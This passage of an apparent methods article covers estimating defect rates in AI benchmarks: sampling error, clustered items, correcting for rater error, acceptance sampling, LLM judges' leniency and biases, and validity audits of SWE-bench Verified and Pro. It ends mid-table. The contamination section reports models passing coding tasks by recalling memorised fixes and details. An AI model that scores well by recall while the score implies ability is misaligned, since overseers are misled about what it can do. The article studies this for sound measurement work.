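Liu and colleagues judged every flagged question because they mainly wanted to test the flags. If they had only wanted the overall rate, 153 judgments would have given a more precise estimate if divided among about 33, 47 and 73 questions from the three groups. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, would have fallen from about 2.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

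Xu and colleagues also sampled some groups more heavily and weighted each score by the inverse of its chance of selection. However, their margin of 5.9 points assumes a simple random sample. The true margin can be wider for a weighted result, because a few scores with large weights may strongly affect that result.

### Several items from one document

The binomial model also assumes that the verdicts on different items are independent. Items generated from the same document often violate this assumption. If the software garbles a table, every question about that table may have a wrong key, so an audit can find five defects with the same cause.

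A common approximation shows how many independent items a clustered sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of sampled items per document and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on items from the same document. Suppose a builder rates 200 items, 20 from each of ten documents, and ρ is 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, so the sample gives about as much information as 42 independent items.

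Chen and colleagues allowed for dependence between questions from the same paper when they calculated how accurately models answered their chemistry questions. The 1,180 questions came from 383 papers, about three from each. The researchers drew papers at random with replacement, kept all the questions from each drawn paper, and recalculated the accuracy. They did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval for accuracy.

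For GPT-5.4, which answered 78.6% correctly, the interval was 75.7% to 81.4%. The textbook formula would have given 76.3% to 80.9%. The wider interval implies that the 1,180 questions gave about as much information as 800 independent ones. This calculation concerns models' answers, and defects may be more or less closely linked than answers are. A builder can still resample documents in the same way to get an interval for a reject rate.

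It is better to spread the audit across documents from the start, for example by drawing one item from each. If documents contributed different numbers of items, the builder then has to weight the results, because a document's only item is certain to be chosen, while each item from a document with eight has a one in eight chance.

Several ratings of the same item are not independent. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), seven language models each judged the same 250 items several times, and judgments of the same item were too strongly correlated for the binomial model to be valid. If three raters judge 100 items, the builder should therefore calculate the interval from the 100 final verdicts, not the 300 ratings.

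### When the sample isn't random

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the builder selects items in a way that favours good ones, the sample will overestimate the benchmark's quality, and a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting that bias.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* took the first ten of the sixty generated scenarios in each of 16 categories, in the order left after filtering. The filter used quality scores, so if the order reflects those scores, the annotators saw the best scenarios. Suppose 2% of the first ten in each category were unacceptable, but 10% of the other fifty were. The estimated rate would be about 2%, while the true rate would be 8.7%. Drawing ten random numbers from 1 to 60 for each category would have avoided the problem without giving annotators more scenarios to rate.

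The audit also drew its 160 scenarios only from the 960 that a model generated. The finished benchmark includes another 112 that experts wrote as examples for the model, so the result doesn't directly apply to the full set of 1,072.

Even a well-spread sample supports claims only about the population it was drawn from. Chen and colleagues' main sample of 600 questions contained only questions that their model had already accepted. It can support a claim about the published benchmark, which also contains only accepted questions. But it can't show what share of flawed candidates the model caught, because the sample leaves those out.

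The experts also rated 60 of the 84 rejected questions, but the paper reports only the average scores for these. To know how many sound questions the filter discarded, a builder would need the number of rejected questions that the experts would have accepted.

### Correcting for raters' mistakes

A random sample estimates the share of items the raters would reject, which can differ from the share that are flawed. To estimate the defect rate, the builder also needs the raters' sensitivity (*Se*), the share of flawed items they reject, and their specificity (*Sp*), the share of sound items they accept. Medical researchers use the same two measures for diagnostic tests.

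Let *d* be the true defect rate and *q* the share of items that the raters reject. Rejects include the flawed items that the raters catch and the sound ones that they wrongly reject:

$$q = d \times Se + (1-d)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for *d* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

$$d = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

The paper warns that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The same reject rate of 5% can correspond to very different defect rates:

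| Flawed items caught | Sound items passed | Defect rate if raters reject 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 40% | 100% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 100% | 8.3% |
| 60% | 98% | 5.2% |
| 60% | 95% | 0% |

In the second row, the raters miss more than half of the flaws. In the last row, every rejection is a mistake, since raters who wrongly reject 5% of sound items would reject 5% of a flawless benchmark. If raters reject 5% of all items at random, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, because their verdicts are unrelated to quality.

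*Se* and *Sp* must describe the builder's whole procedure, including the rule for combining raters. In the earlier example with three raters and 1,000 items, different rules gave pass rates between 66% and 98%. With the right *Se* and *Sp* for each rule, the formula gives the true defect rate of 10%.

The corrected rate still has sampling error. For 10 rejects in 200, the interval for the reject rate was 2.4% to 9.0%. If raters catch 40% of flaws and never reject a sound item, dividing both ends of that interval by 0.4 gives a defect rate between 6% and 22.5%.

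The formula can also give a negative defect rate. With the *Se* and *Sp* in the last row of the table, 6 rejects in 200 items would give −3.6%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* describes such results as inconsistent with the assumed *Se* and *Sp*. But one negative result is weak evidence that the assumed values are wrong, since raters with that *Se* and *Sp* would reject 6 or fewer items in about 12% of samples of 200 even if every item were sound.

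Raters may also judge some groups of items better than others. *Integrating the Rogan-Gladen into Epidemiologic Analyses* explains how to combine the correction with weights that make a sample resemble the population, and notes that the analysis must then allow *Se* and *Sp* to differ between groups. A benchmark builder could correct the reject rate separately for easy and hard items, then weight each result by the number of items in that group.

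### Finding out how often raters are wrong

An ordinary audit doesn't measure *Se* or *Sp*. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that one rating per item generally can't determine the true rate if nobody knows how reliable the raters are, however many items they rate. The builder has to add assumptions, repeated ratings or items that experts have already settled.

Such cases can come from seeds, which are the items with known flaws suggested earlier for checking a cut-off, plus items known to be sound. If raters reject 30 of 50 flawed seeds, the estimate of *Se* is 60%, with an exact interval of 45% to 74%. If they pass 95 of 100 sound seeds, the estimate of *Sp* is 95%, with an interval of 89% to 98%.

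That second interval is a serious problem when defects are rare. In the table, lowering *Sp* from 98% to 95% reduces the estimated defect rate from 5.2% to zero. To estimate an *Sp* of about 97% to within one percentage point, the builder would need more than 1,100 sound seeds, and experts would have to confirm that each one is sound.

Having experts check every item that the raters reject usually takes less work. Suppose they confirm 6 of the 10 rejects as flawed. The raters have then caught flaws in 3% of the sample, and the sound items they rejected by mistake no longer affect the estimate. If *Se* is 60%, the estimated defect rate is 3% divided by 0.6, or 5%. The builder still needs flawed seeds to estimate *Se*, but not sound ones.

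The flawed seeds should resemble the benchmark's natural flaws in kind as well as in subtlety. Suppose raters catch 90% of vague questions and 30% of items with a second correct option. If the seeds contain equal numbers of each, the estimated *Se* is 60%. If four fifths of the benchmark's real flaws are second correct options and the rest are vague questions, the true *Se* is 42%. If the raters never reject sound items, a reject rate of 5% then implies a defect rate of 12%, rather than the 8% calculated from the seeds.

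Builders rarely know in advance how common each kind of natural flaw is, so they can report *Se* for each kind and show how the corrected defect rate changes under different mixes.

### Deciding whether to accept a batch

Sometimes a builder only needs to decide whether a batch of items is good enough to publish or should go back for repair, which doesn't require knowing the defect rate. Manufacturers' standard method for making the same decision about batches of parts is acceptance sampling. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military first used it for bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

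A simple plan sets the number of items to inspect, *n*, and the largest number of rejects allowed, *c*. For a large batch, NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the chance of acceptance as the sum of the binomial probabilities from 0 to *c* rejects:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\; p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The table compares two plans, assuming for now that raters make no mistakes:

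| True defect rate | At most 2 rejects in 50 | At most 10 rejects in 305 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 96% |
| 3% | 81% | 69% |
| 5% | 54% | 10% |
| 10% | 11% | Less than 0.1% |

The smaller plan usually accepts a good batch and rejects a very bad one. But it accepts more than half of batches with 5% defects, so passing it is no evidence that the defect rate is below 5%. The larger plan distinguishes batches with 2% defects from those with 5% fairly well.

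To design a plan, the builder chooses a low defect rate at which the plan should accept nearly every batch and a high one at which it should reject nearly every batch. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch at the low rate, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch at the high rate. With rates of 2% and 5%, the larger plan has a producer's risk of about 4% and a consumer's risk of about 10%.

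Raters can sometimes stop early. In sequential sampling, they judge items one by one and stop as soon as the results clearly favour accepting or rejecting the batch. Klie and colleagues simulated this on two older datasets with known errors in their labels, using a plan meant to accept 1% errors and reject 3%:

| Dataset | Items with errors | Fixed sample | Sequential sample, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
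| News sentences with names marked | 6.4% | 585 | 92 |
| Film reviews marked positive or negative | 2.0% | 682 | 462 |

The saving was much larger for the news sentences because their error rate was clearly too high. The film reviews' error rate fell between the two target rates, so the decision took longer.

A sampling plan works as designed only if the builder applies it once to a batch. If 10% of the batch is defective, a sample of 50 has an 11% chance of passing, but a builder who keeps drawing new samples has a 45% chance of getting a pass within five attempts. Fixing the few flaws found in a failed sample and drawing again has almost the same effect, because most of the flawed items are still in the batch.

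Raters' mistakes also change the risks, because the formula depends on how many items they reject. If they catch only 40% of flawed items and never reject sound ones, a batch with 10% defects looks like one with 4%. The smaller plan would then accept it 68% of the time instead of 11%.

### How many items common claims need

Benchmark papers often claim that few items are defective. The next table shows the smallest random sample that supports such a claim with 95% confidence, depending on how many items the raters reject. It assumes a large benchmark, independent items and raters who make no mistakes.

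| Claim about the defect rate | No rejects | One reject | Two rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Before rating begins, the builder must choose the sample size and the number of rejects allowed. Otherwise, a builder who finds one reject in 59 items could keep rating up to 93 and hope to find no more, which gives a bad benchmark a second chance to pass.

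These are minimum sizes, and a good benchmark can easily fail such a small audit. If 2% of the items are defective, a sample of 59 has only a 30% chance of containing no defective items. Rating 208 items and allowing up to five rejects supports the same claim that less than 5% of the items are defective, and the benchmark would pass about 76% of the time.

Claims with a margin of error need larger samples. To estimate a defect rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, a builder needs to rate roughly 460 items. Narrowing the margin to one point takes about 1,800, because halving the margin requires four times as many items.

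Comparing question writers also requires a large rated sample. If 5% of one model's questions and 10% of another's are defective, the builder needs to rate about 435 questions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

No practical sample can support the claim that a benchmark has no defects. If exactly one of 1,000 items is flawed, the builder has to rate 950 of them to have a 95% chance of including the flawed one, and the raters then have to notice the flaw.

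All these numbers are higher when raters are less reliable. If raters catch 60% of flaws and never reject a sound item, a defect rate of 5% produces a reject rate of only 3%. A builder who wants to claim a defect rate below 5% then needs 99 items without a reject instead of 59. If the raters catch only 40% of flaws, the builder needs 149.

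## Language models as raters

Estimating a defect rate precisely can take hundreds of human ratings. A language model can rate every item far more cheaply, so many benchmark builders use one as a rater, or LLM judge. If the judge rates every item, its pass rate has no sampling error, but that rate can still be wrong because the judge makes mistakes.

### How a model judge scores an item

Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge to screen their chemistry questions, and they publish its prompt. The prompt explains what the benchmark should test and includes the question, the options, the picture, the marked answer and the sentence from the source paper that supports it. The judge scores each question from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The rubric defines scores of 5, 3 and 1 for each criterion, but not 2 or 4.

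The judge has to explain its reasoning on each criterion before it gives the score. A language model writes its reply from start to finish, so only reasoning written before the score can affect it. Models can also favour an option because of its position. Averaging over three runs with shuffled options reduces this effect, along with random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct an error the judge makes every time, such as misreading a molecule in the same way.

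One instruction may make this judge too lenient on questions with more than one correct option. Under it, the judge should not lower a question's score because other options sound reasonable, since good distractors should sound reasonable, but a second correct option would too. The judge also receives the answer key before it scores, whereas the chemists in the same study had to answer the question first.

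A builder can also have the model answer the question first. In BenchMaker, the question generator from *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the model that wrote a question answers it several times. If its most common answer differs from the key, the model compares the reasoning behind the two and picks one. On maths questions, this step raised a score for correct keys from 0.928 to 0.987, where 1 is the level of a human-written benchmark. Because the same model writes, answers and decides, the check misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

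### Eight chemists and one judge

Chen and colleagues tested their judge against eight chemists, who rated 600 accepted questions and 60 rejected ones on the same four criteria. AC2, which gives partial credit for close scores and subtracts a chance term, measures agreement on the accepted questions:

| Criterion | Accepted: experts | Accepted: judge | AC2, judge and experts | Rejected: experts | Rejected: judge |
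|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible distractors | 4.50 | 4.45 | 0.948 | 3.90 | 3.85 |
| Meaningful question | 4.42 | 4.47 | 0.936 | 4.23 | 4.23 |
| One best answer | 4.43 | 4.46 | 0.929 | 3.89 | 3.93 |
| Picture needed | 4.75 | 4.63 | 0.861 | 2.70 | 2.69 |
| Average | 4.53 | 4.50 | 0.919 | 3.68 | 3.68 |

Agreement among the experts averaged an AC2 of 0.913, about the same as their agreement with the judge. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge can screen questions at scale.

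The accepted questions can't show much about the judge's ability, because nearly all the scores are high. On whether a question has one best answer, the experts gave only 4s and 5s. Choosing randomly between those two scores, as in the earlier coin-toss example, or giving every question a 5 without reading it is enough for an AC2 of about 0.94. So the reported 0.929 doesn't show that the judge can tell questions with one clearly best answer from doubtful ones.

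The study gives good evidence that the accepted questions are sound. All 600 also reached the same cut-off on the experts' scores. Before seeing any evidence from the source papers, at least five of the eight experts chose the keyed answer on 94.0% of the questions, and it was the most popular option on 99.7%.

On 414 questions, two or three experts chose a distractor, and on 321 of these, those experts did not all choose the same one. Random choices among the three distractors would produce almost exactly that number, so there is little sign that the questions had a second correct option.

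As a further check on whether the questions need the picture, three leading models answered all 600 with and without it. They got 74.0% to 78.5% right with the picture and 20.5% to 24.5% without it, which is no better than guessing. Running the 84 rejected questions without the picture would test the judge just as directly, since it usually rejected questions for not needing the picture.

None of this shows how much the judge contributed. The keys came from published papers, and 93.4% of the candidates passed, so most of the accepted questions would probably have been good without screening.

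The 60 rejected questions test the judge better because their scores are lower. The experts, who did not know the judge's decisions, gave average scores within 0.05 points of the judge's on every criterion. But the judge gave its lowest score to "one best answer" on only about 12 of the 60, which is little evidence about a defect that can cause a correct reply to be marked wrong.

Matching averages can also hide disagreement about single questions. Yuan and colleagues checked 80 randomly chosen BenchMaker items by hand and found three with wrong keys and three with confusing questions. Their judge flagged five items, so the two defect rates were close, at 7.5% and 6.3%. Only three items were on both lists:

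| | People found a flaw | People found no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the item | 3 | 2 |
| Judge passed the item | 3 | 72 |

The judge missed three of the six flaws that people found. With so few flaws, the exact 95% interval for the share it catches runs from 12% to 88%. Chen and colleagues would need to publish a table like this for their 660 questions to show how often the judge and the experts rejected the same questions.

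### One benchmark, four pass rates

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPM-Bench*, generated 2,703 questions about microscope images and had four models, but no people, rate a sample of 200. Each model scored five criteria from 1 to 5, including these two:

| Judge | Question clarity | Answer correctness | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.64 | 4.03 | 3.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.93 | 4.12 | 4.10 |
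| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.92 | 4.72 | 4.47 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 4.35 | 4.81 | 4.71 |

The judges' average ratings differ by 0.85 points on the same questions, and without human ratings we can't tell which judge is closest to the truth. This weakens Xiao and colleagues' claim that the ratings are strong evidence of near-expert quality.

A gap of that size can greatly change the pass rate at a fixed cut-off. Suppose one judge scores 25% of items at 5, 40% at 4, 31% at 3 and 4% at 2. Its average is 3.86, like GPT-5.5's, and 65% of the items pass at a cut-off of 4. A second judge scores 76% of the items at 5, 19% at 4 and 5% at 3. Its average is 4.71, like Qwen's, and 95% pass. Screening with the first judge would discard seven times as many items as screening with the second.

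A builder should therefore set the cut-off separately for each judge, using items that experts have already classified. If Qwen gives a 4 to the kind of item that GPT gives a 3, the two judges need different cut-offs to apply the same standard. The builder should repeat this step after changing the prompt or the model version.

All four models scored clarity lowest of the five criteria. This ranking doesn't depend on how strict each model is, so the wording of the questions is a sensible place to look for problems.

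### What judges miss

A lenient judge may also miss particular kinds of flaw. Kim, Khalil and Shin, in *Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items*, gave the same instructions to one expert and four OpenAI models. Each rated 18 generated questions for seventh and eighth graders as 1 (unusable), 2 (needs changes) or 3 (ready, or nearly so). On several parts of the form, the expert gave about 11% of the questions a 1, while the models rarely or never gave that rating. One model, o3-mini, gave the answer options of all 18 questions the same score, so those scores can't be used to find the worst ones.

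Only one expert rated the items, so personal strictness could explain much of the gap. The expert's comments are more informative than the scores because other people can check them. The expert flagged vague scientific jargon, a one-sided cultural assumption and an answer that appeared word for word in the passage. When an item had a wording problem, the models' comments often covered only whether it was easy or hard. Software could find the copied answer by comparing it with the passage, so a benchmark builder needn't rely on a rater for that.

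Judges can also accept answers that make no sense. Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, describe a shared task in which models scored answers to questions about a text from 0 to 100. The organisers spoiled some of the inputs by shuffling the words of an answer or swapping in a text of a different kind. These are the average scores:

| Judge | Intact | Spoiled |
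|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 55 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66 | 13 |

Most of the spoiled inputs should have scored close to 0, but Mistral's scores barely fell. In one case, the text described the election committee of a Czech political party and the question asked how bacteria produce human insulin. A model ignored the text and explained the process, and Gemma gave the explanation 95. A benchmark builder would count this as a failure to check faithfulness, because the text doesn't support the answer, however plausible it sounds. In another case, Gemma gave 100 both to the correct reply, which said a statement was true, and to a reply that called the same statement false.

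Using two judges helps with some of these errors. Šindelář and Bojar suggest treating disagreement between judges as a warning, because judges agreed less often on most kinds of spoiled input. But when the question's words were shuffled, Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano placed 85% of the answers in the same third of the scale, compared with 82% for ordinary answers.

These models were small and rated answers instead of test items, so the scores don't show how often a leading model would make such mistakes. But anyone building a benchmark can run the same check by pairing questions with the wrong passages or answer keys and having the judge rate them. A judge that passes many of these mismatched items is not fit for screening.

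### Correcting for the length of the judge's analysis

Yuan and colleagues looked for bias on MATH, a set of human-written problems whose answer keys they assume to be right, so the judge's correctness scores should not depend on the kind of problem. But o3-mini rated harder or longer problems slightly lower for correctness and slightly higher for relevance.

Both patterns disappeared when the researchers held the length of the judge's analysis constant. Their explanation is that hard problems lead to long analyses, which give the judge more chances to make a mistake and to mention the topic. The correlations with length were weak, about −0.11 for correctness and 0.15 for relevance, and a second judge model showed the same pattern.

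To compare question generators fairly, they remove the effect of length with a regression:

$$f_i = \beta_i + \beta_{\text{len}} \times \text{length} + \varepsilon$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the judge's score for generator *i*, β<sub>i</sub> is the corrected score, β<sub>len</sub> is the effect of length, and ε is an offset that sets the human-written benchmark's score to 1. Suppose each extra 100 words lowers the score by 0.02. One generator's questions score 0.90 with 400-word analyses, and another's score 0.86 with 600-word analyses. At 400 words, both would score 0.90. A builder needs scores for individual items to estimate the effect of length, because one average per generator can't separate quality from length.

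The correction assumes that length itself is not evidence of flaws. That is reasonable on MATH if all its answer keys are right. On generated questions, a judge may write more because it has found a real problem, and the regression would then restore points that the question should have lost.

The corrected scores also depend on which benchmark's score is set to 1. BenchMaker's language questions scored 1.032 for correctness, slightly above MMLU-Pro, but their answer keys could still contain errors. Balepur and colleagues found that many MMLU-Pro items have a second correct option.

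### When the judge resembles the question writer

A wrong answer key usually comes from plausible but faulty reasoning, which a similar model may repeat when it judges the question. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to write questions and GPT-5.2 to judge them. Yuan and colleagues used o3-mini to judge GPT-4o mini's questions so that the model would not judge its own work, but both models come from OpenAI.

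Chen and colleagues reply that judges from other developers agree with the experts at least as well. On the 600 accepted questions, average AC2 was 0.938 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.949 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 0.919 for GPT-5.2. The largest difference was on whether a question needs the picture, where Claude reached 0.952, Gemini 0.973 and GPT-5.2 0.861. This is reasonable evidence that the high ratings of the accepted questions aren't specific to OpenAI's models.

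The comparison is much weaker evidence about blind spots, because it includes only questions that GPT-5.2 had already accepted, and a judge that gave 5s to everything would also agree closely with the experts. Judges from different developers can also miss the same flaws because they learn from much of the same text. In the earlier experiment on coding tests, Claude missed every unfair test that GPT missed.

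A benchmark builder can measure how much two judges' errors overlap by planting flaws in some questions and comparing which ones each judge misses. If both miss mostly the same flaws, human checks are a better use of the budget than a second judge.

A separate problem is that a judge may favour questions written by its own model family. *SPM-Bench*'s ratings can't show whether this happened. A Gemini model wrote the questions, and the Gemini judge was more generous than two of the other judges but less generous than Qwen. It might be just as generous to questions from other models. To test for favouritism, the builder would need to have each judge rate questions from several models and check whether it is more generous to its own family's.

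### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

People can check a random sample of the items that a judge has rated, and the builder can use the difference to correct the judge's overall result. Survey statisticians have long used this idea, and a version of it is known in machine learning as prediction-powered inference. The estimated defect rate is:

$$\hat{d} = J + (h - j)$$

*J* is the share of all items that the judge rejects. Within the checked sample, *j* is the share that the judge rejects and *h* is the share that people find flawed. In Yuan and colleagues' sample of 80, *j* was 6.25% and *h* was 7.5%. If the judge had rejected 8% of a set of several thousand items, the corrected estimate would be 8 + (7.5 − 6.25), or 9.25%.

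Because the sample is random, the judge's leniency or strictness cancels out on average. Unlike the rater-error formula, this method does not need separate estimates of how often the judge catches flaws and how often it passes sound items. It needs only the sample, but it assumes the human verdicts are correct.

How much the judge helps depends on how often it agrees with people about single items. For a large set, the standard error is roughly:

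$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of (human verdict} - \text{judge verdict)}}{n}}$$

Each verdict is 1 for a flaw and 0 otherwise, and *n* is the number of items people checked. In the sample of 80, people and the judge disagreed on five items, which gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The human verdicts alone would give 2.9, so adding thousands of model ratings barely reduces the error. If the judge had caught five of the six flaws and flagged nothing else, the standard error would have been 1.2 points, about the same as if people had checked 450 items without the judge.

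A builder can get more from a mediocre judge by giving it less weight:

$$\hat{d} = h + w\,(J - j)$$

Setting *w* = 1 gives the first formula, and setting *w* = 0 leaves out the judge. For the 80 items, the best weight is about 0.56. The estimate becomes 8.5% and the standard error falls to 2.5 points, as if people had checked about 109 items. With so few flaws, the weight and the standard errors are rough estimates, so a real audit would need a larger sample.

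The method only helps if the judge's verdicts vary. Once a builder has removed every item the judge rejected, *J* and *j* are both 0 for the published set, and the estimate is just the human defect rate, *h*. The judge's accept-or-reject verdicts then can't make an audit of the remaining items more precise, so the audit's precision depends on how many of them people check.

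## What a passed audit shows about validity

Suppose experts check a random sample of a benchmark's items and accept 95% of them. This is good evidence about the items, but people read benchmark results to learn about models, such as whether a model that scores 80% on medical questions knows medicine. Psychologists have long studied the same problem in school exams and personality tests, and they call it validity.

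*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability a test is meant to measure, which psychologists call the construct. One part of construct validity is content validity, which a test has if its content represents all the important aspects of that ability.

Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the test itself. Scores on a set of medical items might support the claim that a model can recall drug trial results, but not that it gives patients good advice. Messick also warns against relying only on experts' judgments that a test's content is relevant. The content validity index collects these judgments one item at a time, so despite its name it can't show that a questionnaire covers everything important.

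According to Messick, scores can mislead in two main ways. A test can leave out parts of the construct, or its scores can depend on things unrelated to the construct. Unrelated demands can make a test too hard, as when a science exam requires advanced reading skills. Clues in the wording, or material that some test-takers already know, can make it too easy.

### From acceptable items to a measured ability

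To get from "95% of the sampled items are acceptable" to "the score measures the ability", a builder needs several premises:

| Premise | Can item ratings support it? |
|---|---|
| The sample represents the whole set. | No. This depends on how the builder drew the sample. |
| Raters reject flawed items and accept sound ones. | Partly. The builder also has to test the raters on items with known flaws. |
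| Nearly all items are clear, relevant and correctly keyed. | Yes, given a random sample and accurate raters. |
| Together, the items cover the ability. | No, if raters see one item at a time. |
| Models succeed by using the ability and fail for lack of it. | Partly. Raters can catch a wrong key, but not a memorized answer. |
| The items separate stronger models from weaker ones. | No. |
| The scores fit other evidence about the ability. | No. |

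Benchmark builders often leave out the evidence of validity that ratings can't provide. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences up to 2024. Models had written at least some of the items in 31.2% of the benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted modest evidence, such as an argument that the design reflected what users want. The benchmark was compared with others on similar abilities in 35.2% of the papers, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because the average kappa was only 0.52 for the 46 papers that the experts reviewed twice.

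### What raters miss when they see one item at a time

A benchmark's coverage can be poor even if every item is good. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can do arithmetic with larger numbers, which is harder for models.

Screening can even make coverage worse. OpenAI screened the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with three raters per task. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that it favours clearly described problems. Programmers often have to work from vague requests, so removing vague tasks made the benchmark less like their work. Around 90% of the remaining tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half come from one project, the web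 framework Django, and over 80% come from five projects.

Raters also can't detect redundancy when they judge items one at a time. If half of a 200-item medical benchmark asked for the Lorvanex figure in different words, raters could accept every version, but a model that gets this one number right would gain 50 percentage points.

Difficulty depends on the models as well as the items. When Majurski and Matuszek had GPT-4.1 mini write a benchmark, nearly every model they tested scored close to 100% because the questions gave away too much detail. Such questions can be clear and faithful, but they can't show which model is better. Items of medium difficulty can have the same problem. If strong and weak models each answer an item correctly half the time, it adds only noise to a comparison between them.

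Some shortcuts are visible only across many items. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* reports that in several subjects of MMLU, many models tend to choose the option "All of the above". Outside econometrics, this option was usually correct when it appeared, so models that tended to choose it scored unusually high on hard questions. A rater who sees only one of these questions has no reason to object to it.

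Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is a property of the model rather than the item, so the same item can test reasoning in one model and memory in another.

### Later audits of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's re-examination of its screened benchmark. OpenAI had its o3 model attempt each of the 500 tasks 64 times and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers then reviewed each selected task, and another team checked every objection.

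They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details a correct solution need not have. In 26, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description didn't specify. The remaining 7 had other problems.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests cause failures. But the 82 flawed tasks alone mean that at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed.

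The audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, some of which may also be flawed. Tests that check too little can make a task look easy, and a model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the original solution. In the earlier experiment, the pair of language models flagged 23% of the benchmark. Some of those flags were probably wrong, but the result also suggests that the total share of flawed tasks is above 16.4%.

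Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. They reached the 5% figure by assuming the same rate among the other unsolved tasks, and the 10% figure by also assuming it among tasks that only one or two systems had solved. Because no system had solved any of the 40 tasks, they should have contained at least as large a share of flaws as OpenAI's 138. OpenAI therefore probably found a higher rate because it inspected the tasks more closely.

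The flaws that the original raters missed are hard to see by reading. One task asks for a program that draws diagrams of code to be changed so it also shows the types of function arguments. The tests import a helper function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions it. A model that solves the problem with a differently named helper fails before any test runs. Another task comes from a code change that fixed three problems in one function. Its description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

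One objection was enough to remove a task, so all three original raters must have accepted both of these tasks. To notice the flaws, a rater has to compare the tests with the description line by line and imagine other correct solutions. Models' failed attempts make this easier, because a correct fix that fails the tests points to the unstated requirement.

The strict rule probably caught most of the flawed tasks. By the earlier rough estimate, about three quarters of the tasks that OpenAI removed, or about 870, were really flawed. If 16.4% of the roughly 540 accepted tasks are also flawed, the rule missed about 90 flawed tasks and caught roughly nine in ten. One in six accepted tasks would still be flawed because so many of the candidates were.

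OpenAI also found contamination. It used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning when Django had introduced that parameter.

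OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but later withdrew this advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents carried out a review in which a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) were classified as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

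Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate applies to the whole public set, because the filter covered every task. It could be too low if the filter missed broken tasks, or too high if the engineers expected to find flaws because they reviewed only flagged tasks. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have tested for that bias.

The best model's score on SWE-bench Pro is too high to come from sound tasks alone. It passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, but the agents counted only 531 sound ones. By their count, the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and by the engineers' count at least 105. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little and accept incomplete fixes. The agents considered this the main problem in 30 tasks (4.1% of the total) and the engineers in 69 (9.4%), which is too few to explain every pass on a broken task. The model may have guessed or remembered what the tests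 in the other broken tasks required.

### When a small share of defects matters

A defect rate has very different effects on different comparisons. Let *d* be the share of flawed items, *a* the share of sound items that a model answers correctly, and *g* the share of flawed items on which it gets credit. Its score is:

$$\text{score} = (1-d)\,a + d\,g$$

Models can differ in *g* for reasons unrelated to ability. One may make the same mistake as the answer key, and another may remember the key. In this table, 5% of the items are flawed, and the weaker model in each pair gets credit on more of them:

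| Models compared | Sound items correct | Flawed items credited | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling pair, better model | 70% | 10% | 67.0% |
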